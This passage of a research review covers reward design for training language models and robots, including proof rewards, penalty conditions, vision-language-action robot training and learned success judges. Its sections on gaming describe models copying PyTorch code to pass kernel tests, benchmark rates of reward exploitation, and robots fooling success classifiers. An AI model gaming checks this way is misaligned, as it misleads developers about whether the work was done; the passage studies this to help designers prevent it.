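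Step-by-step rewards worked better for theorem proving. Lean breaks a proof into goals, and the model received a reward whenever it reduced the number left. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 with outcome-only rewards. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 5.4 and 8.5, and three of the five outcome-only runs became unstable and had to be stopped. Both rewards led to nearly perfect success in the runs that finished, so the gain was in speed and stability. An earlier single run had suggested a 2.4-fold speed-up, but repeating it reversed the result, which is a good reason to distrust single runs in this field.

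Penalties bring a different danger, because the easiest way to avoid a forbidden action is to do nothing, much as standard algorithms learned to stand still on Pitfall. When the researchers penalized failed proof commands and gave no other reward, success fell to zero in all three runs. The paper sets four conditions for avoiding this trap and other kinds of gaming:

1. Penalize a specific action that a program can detect, and never a lack of progress.
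2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Give credit for the acceptable alternative, such as checking a file before changing it.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes that alternative, if necessary by showing it examples, and use a program to detect it instead of a learned judge.

With penalties and credits added to the outcome reward, a 4-billion-parameter model working in a computer terminal averaged 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, down from 3.71. It also took about three times as many useful actions, so it hadn't become passive. It solved about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% for outcome-only training, a difference well within the variation between runs. Success was so rare that the experiment can't show whether the penalties would hold back a more capable agent. On simpler administrative and customer-service tasks, which the model could solve, the same method removed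 nearly all rule violations and kept success high.

The rules also have to fit the task. In simulated airline customer service, general rules about checking before acting led the agent to avoid risky but necessary calls. Rules drawn from the airline's policy prevented this, but the agent still did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone. Such rules can be used to check whether a booking change is allowed, but not whether it's the change the customer wants.

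The evidence against a learned judge is weaker than the paper suggests. In one test, a model judging its own rule violations caught all of them, and about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. When those judgements were used as the penalty, the agent never completed the task. When a program applied the same rules, the average success rate over three runs was 0.33, but the runs varied so much that probably only one succeeded. The first author works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls for customers, and the method has not yet been tested on live calls.

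### Passing the tests without doing the task

Models can game outcome checks too. *Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs for graphics processors. Each kernel was meant to replace working code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch code or wrapped it in other code. The result ran correctly and earned a reward, although the model hadn't written the kernel.

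This reward was sparse, since a kernel that didn't work earned nothing, but it was not faithful. The designers wanted a new kernel, and passing the tests was only a proxy for writing one. The mug robot that holds its mug in front of the camera also exploits a difference between what is rewarded and what its designers wanted.

The difficulty of the task made the problem worse, because GRPO reinforces a rare trick very strongly when honest successes are missing. If one of 16 answers passes by copying and the rest are honest failures, GRPO gives the copied answer a credit of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. If half the answers had passed, each passing answer would have received a credit of only 1.

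The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could write more of the kernels properly. On tasks that called for combining several operations into one kernel, it still avoided the main work by combining the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's functions for these operations.

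*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested finished models for similar behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited flaws in 13.9% of its test tasks, the highest rate of any model tested, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, did so in 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in none. R1-Zero's training on rule-based rewards may have caused the difference between it and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

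If a designer wants sound reasoning, a correct maths answer is only a proxy for success, because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model learned more from their large step scorer's verdicts on whole solutions than from checks of the final answer, probably because the scorer rejected some of these badly reasoned solutions. In one of Cheng's runs, the answer check accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

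The rewards that were gamed could all be earned without doing the intended work. Density doesn't explain which rewards failed. The model gamed the kernel reward even though it was sparse, and proofs in Lean still had to satisfy the checker when credit for closing goals was dense.

Reward density probably affects how quickly a model finds such a flaw. A learned step scorer can give slightly more reward for a slightly more convincing phrase, so the model can improve its trick gradually. Under a pass-or-fail test, the model earns nothing until it stumbles on a complete trick or a complete solution. This gives some protection, but less when the trick is as easy as copying the reference code.

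Flaws in a written rule are also easier to fix than flaws in a learned scorer. Once the kernel researchers had seen the trick, they could ban PyTorch functions with one new rule. A learned scorer that overvalues confident prose can't be fixed by changing one line, and the resources needed to retrain such scorers were one reason DeepSeek gave up on process rewards.

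## Robots pretrained on demonstrations and then trained on success

Many robots now start reward training as language models do, with a policy that has already learned from examples. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cream cheese in the bowl", and outputs movements for the robot. Developers usually start with a model that can process images and text, then train it to reproduce the movements in demonstrations, most of which come from people steering a robot by remote control. Some VLAs generate movements much as a language model generates text. They represent each number in a motor command as one of 256 tokens, output a short sequence of commands, and then receive new camera images.

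Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, and they mostly show the task going well. A robot that drifts slightly off course can end up in situations that no demonstration covers, so a policy trained only by imitation may fail often. A 1-or-0 reward can still be useful if the policy sometimes succeeds. At a 17% success rate, about 78% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, by the same formula as for language models. An arm that moves at random would almost never produce a mixed group on a task that takes hundreds of movements.

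### Success rates before and after

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. Training works like this:

1. The model attempts a task eight times in a simulator from the same starting scene. It samples its action tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The simulator gives an attempt 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
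3. The program discards groups in which every attempt had the same result, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups.
4. GRPO updates the model from these groups.

The demonstrations for a task tend to look alike, so the model's attempts do too. To get more variety, Li and colleagues sampled actions more randomly and let the probability of unlikely actions rise further in each update. On long tasks, each of these changes raised the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, as did discarding groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed.

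| Test | Demonstrations per task | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO's ten long tasks | 1 | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 simulated tasks for two arms | 1,000 | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on real arms | 1,000, all simulated | 17.5% | 38.5% |

A model trained on one demonstration per task and then on reward did better than a model trained on 50 demonstrations per task without reward. Li and colleagues also trained models on nine of ten tasks and tested them on the tenth. Continued imitation training often reduced success on the unseen task to zero, while reward training usually raised it, in one case from 43% to 72%.

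The policies used on the real arms were trained entirely in simulation. On one task, picking up a bottle, the imitation-trained policy failed all 50 real attempts and the reward-trained one succeeded in 14%. Despite those 50 failures, the robot presumably had some successes in the simulator to learn from.

### When the starting policy never succeeds

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the starting policy on five RoboTwin tasks by changing the number of demonstrations:

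| Demonstrations per task | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The model with no demonstrations of these tasks never succeeded at them, even though it had learned from a large collection of other robot data, and reward training did not change that. If the program applied its sampling rule literally, it would never fill its first batch. With 100 demonstrations, reward training raised the success rate almost to the level that imitation alone reached with 1,000.

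The starting success rate doesn't fully explain how much a policy improves. For a policy pretrained on 100 demonstrations, reward training raised the success rate from 9.4% to 51.6% on moving a can next to a pot, but only from 10.1% to 18.8% on placing a phone on a stand.

One possible reason is that the can task has an easy solution that the demonstrations don't show. In every demonstration, the arm grasps the can, lifts it and sets it down beside the pot. During reward training, the policy learned to push the can there instead, a behaviour Li and colleagues call "pushcut". A reward for grasping would have discouraged this. Whether pushing is an improvement depends on what the designer wants, since it would be a bad way to move an open can of paint. As with the mug robot's broken glass, the success-only reward doesn't include the designer's preference.

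Developers who can't collect demonstrations need another source of early successes or another reward. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) considers a new type of robot with no recordings. The original OpenVLA learned from 970,000 demonstrations on other robots, but successes on the new one may be too rare to learn from, so the paper uses dense rewards computed by a simulator. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) instead has a coding agent write and refine programs that control the robot. On two simulated tasks, these programs succeeded in an average of 139 out of 400 attempts, while PPO never succeeded. The VLA can then learn from those successes.

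### Human corrections on a real robot

SimpleVLA-RL uses at least 512 attempts for each update. At 20 seconds per attempt, one real robot would take almost three hours to make that many. Training on real robots requires a method that learns more from each attempt.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes a system called HIL-SERL. Its policy is a network much smaller than a VLA, with a pretrained image recogniser. It learns one task at a time from a success-only reward and 20 to 30 demonstrations.

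A person watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The program keeps the demonstrations and the robot's own experience in two separate stores, and adds these corrections to both. Half of each training batch comes from one store and half from the other, so the robot keeps training on useful actions even when its own attempts fail. The person steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

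Luo and colleagues warn against long human takeovers that end in success, because they make the robot's value estimates too high for situations where a person completed the task.

| Task | Training time | Imitation alone | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
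| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Average over all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% |

Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. The imitation policies had the same amount of human data, so the difference comes from how the robot used it. The robots trained on success were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. This is because a discounted reward for success is larger when the robot finishes sooner, while an imitation policy copies the demonstrator's pace.

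The Jenga robot learned without human corrections, from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, because nobody can usefully intervene in the middle of a whip stroke. On tasks that involve grasping, the reward included a small penalty for using the gripper, so it wasn't strictly success-only.

### A small network that adjusts a large one

Training a whole VLA by trial and error takes a lot of computing power. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) freeze the VLA and train a small *residual* policy for each task. The VLA proposes an action, the small policy adds a correction, and the robot carries out the sum. A limit on the size of the correction keeps the robot close to the VLA's behaviour early in training, before the small policy has learned useful corrections.

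The only reward is 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. The program first runs the VLA alone and stores 50 successful attempts for each task, then draws half of every training batch from these attempts. So this method also depends on a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. The success rate dipped at first, as the small policy moved away from the VLA's behaviour, but eventually passed 95% on each of more than 120 simulated tasks.

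The researchers then used the small policies to improve the VLA. The VLA controlled the robot for a random number of steps, and the small policy took over from there. The recordings show how to recover from the VLA's own mistakes, which human demonstrations rarely do. After the VLA learned to imitate them, the average success rate on three sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 91.8% to 99.2% for OpenVLA and from 93.4% to 97.2% for π0, another VLA. Xiao and colleagues report a 100% success rate on real arms, and one pair of arms plugged in and unplugged a graphics card for an hour without help.

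### Checking whether the robot succeeded

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can check success exactly. A real robot needs a sensor, a person or a trained model to do this.

HIL-SERL trains a separate image classifier for each task on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect. Luo and colleagues report that the classifiers are usually more than 95% accurate, and they add more images when they notice false positives or false negatives.

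Errors in the success check matter most when success is rare. Suppose the check passes every real success but also 5% of failed attempts. If the robot succeeds half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct rewards and 25 false ones. If it succeeds 1% of the time, they produce 10 correct rewards and about 50 false ones, so most of the rewards the robot learns from are mistakes.

The robot can also learn to cause these mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier labels a memory card resting on top of its slot as fully inserted 80% of the time. A policy that inserts the card properly in 60% of attempts and visibly drops it in the rest earns 0.6 on average. A policy that rests the card on the slot every time and never inserts it earns 0.8. The reward is still 1 or 0 and still meant to measure success, but it ranks a policy that always fails above one that usually succeeds, because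 it depends on whether the card looks inserted, which is only a proxy for success.

An accuracy test might not reveal this. Suppose the classifier is tested on 1,200 images, 20 of which show a resting card. If it gets 16 of those wrong and everything else right, its accuracy is 98.7%. The problem appears only when the robot starts producing many resting cards. The designer can then add those images to the failures and retrain the classifier, or find a check that is harder to fool. One such check is whether the computer starts up, as it did after Luo and colleagues' robot had assembled a whole motherboard.

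*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general model for judging attempts at many tasks, so that developers don't need a new classifier for each one. The model scores a video of the whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Its training set has 45,072 scored examples, mostly from collections of successful demonstrations.

A model trained only on successes can't learn to recognise failure, so the researchers made examples of failure from successful ones. They reversed hindsight relabelling by pairing videos with the wrong instruction, for instance matching a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Without these two kinds of example, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

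They then used different judges to train a real arm, and tested each policy 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Judge's average error (1–5 scale) | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Person, 1 or 0 | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |

The 1-or-0 reward given by a person worked best. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task, which is manageable for two tasks but not for thousands.

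In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that learned progress scores worked almost as well as the simulator's own 1-or-0 reward, while a learned 1-or-0 judge did much worse. The sparse reward therefore worked when it was accurate, and the learned judge did worse because of its mistakes. A likely reason is that a 1-or-0 judge that mistakes a near miss for a success gives it the full reward, while a progress judge that scores it one level too high gives it only one extra point.

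### Scoring progress from video

RoboReward still gives only one score per attempt. Other models released in 2026 score the robot's progress throughout the attempt, which also helps with credit assignment. They measure progress with a neural network that uses camera images, instead of the handwritten distances and stages used in the Lego study.

Correct scores for training such a model are hard to find. A common shortcut is to use elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% progress. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead a robot in training. Progress always increases in these examples, so the model may keep raising its score after the robot drops a cup. The robot then receives a reward for the actions that made it drop the cup.

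Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *DenseReward* by creating failures in a simulator. They make the gripper close beside the object, switch off collision avoidance, or twist the arm until the object falls. Because the timing of each mistake is known in the simulator, the program can lower the score at that moment. Including recordings from other sources, the training and test data contain 26,579 attempts and about 7.6 million frames.

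DenseReward's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for RoboReward 8B. This test favours DenseReward because the correct answers follow the same scoring rules as its training data. On recordings of real robots, its error rose to 0.259.

When Fang and colleagues added the score to the reward for a real robot arm, its success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each rate comes from only 10 attempts, so the gains are two and three extra successes. In simulation, policies trained with the score did as well as or better than those trained on success alone.

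Event2Reward learns from real failures. Nie and colleagues began with about 100,000 recordings of real robots. A language model and human annotators marked where the robot stalled, lost progress or recovered, and they agreed on the main category for 88% of one group of 8,146 recordings. If a robot drops a cup, training only requires the score to be lower after the drop than before it or after the recovery, so nobody had to decide whether a dropped cup means 20% or 30% progress. Elapsed time in smooth demonstrations sets the overall scale.

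Nie and colleagues use the predicted progress as a potential, as in the bicycle section, and set it to zero once the episode ends. They add the resulting shaping reward to the reward for success. The progress model stays fixed while the policy trains, so its mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This protection is useful because the model's scores are far from perfect. In a test on failed attempts where the robot permanently lost progress, an earlier version satisfied only 54% of the required comparisons, up from 42% with elapsed time alone.

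The table compares success rates on LIBERO after the same amount of practice. Robometer is another learned progress model.

| Tasks | Success reward only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| Long | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward gained an average of 18 percentage points over the success reward alone. Robometer's progress score helped on two sets of tasks and hurt on the other two.

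These results don't conflict with the 99.1% success rate that SimpleVLA-RL reached on LIBERO with a success-only reward. Except on the long tasks, Nie and colleagues allowed only 200,000 steps per task, which is 1,000 attempts of 200 steps each, or about two SimpleVLA-RL updates. The progress score mainly reduces the practice needed, which is much more valuable on a real robot. After 30 minutes of real-world training on three insertion tasks, success averaged 60% with the progress score and 23% with the success reward alone. On three other tasks, the averages were 90% and 67%.

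### Earning a high score without finishing

When developers reward a robot's level of progress, and not only changes in it, the robot can collect reward by staying where it is. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with models that score how well a camera image matches the instruction. The image always resembles the instruction a little, so irrelevant actions still get small positive scores, and agents can accumulate these instead of making progress.

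MARVL addresses this by measuring the scores during the first 10,000 steps, setting a threshold from them, and sharply reducing any score below it. Zhou and colleagues also found that the original model grouped images more by camera angle than by task, so they retrained it to separate camera angle from task.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler remedy for lingering. Its model predicts the probability that the robot will eventually succeed. If that probability were the reward, a robot that stayed at 0.8 for 100 steps would earn 80, while one that finished after 20 steps would earn about 16. Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from every prediction, so the first robot gets −20 and the second gets −4. This works as long as the robot can't end the episode early by failing.

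Fang and colleagues use the same subtraction on their real robot. In simulation, they keep the progress score positive but scale it so that it adds up to at most 1 over an episode, while success earns 1. This limits the reward for waiting but doesn't remove it. A robot at 0.9 with half the episode left earns 0.45 by waiting. If it rarely completes the last step, it may still do better to wait, like the Lego arm that held on to its brick. With Event2Reward's potential-based term, waiting at 0.9 gives a slightly negative reward.

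*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, describes further weaknesses. Artificial failures need to be physically plausible, because a policy could exploit any unrealistic details they contain. A model that sees only the last few frames may be unable to tell whether the robot is picking up its first object or its second, so it would need a memory of completed steps. The survey also warns that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measures progress correctly, since an inaccurate reward can still help train a policy.

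A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the robot starts doing things that weren't in the scorer's training data. Wu and colleagues therefore keep retraining theirs on the robot's latest attempts. It needs only the final result of each attempt, not demonstrations or progress labels. For the last step, the scorer learns to predict that result, and for every earlier step it learns to match its own prediction one step later, much as in Q-learning. On real robots, their method raised success rates by 20 to 26 percentage points over the imitation-trained policies. In unfamiliar conditions, it did 15 to 20 points better than using a fixed scorer. The final results still have to be right. If a camera mistook a resting memory card for an inserted one, the scorer would learn to give high scores to the steps that led to the failed insertion.
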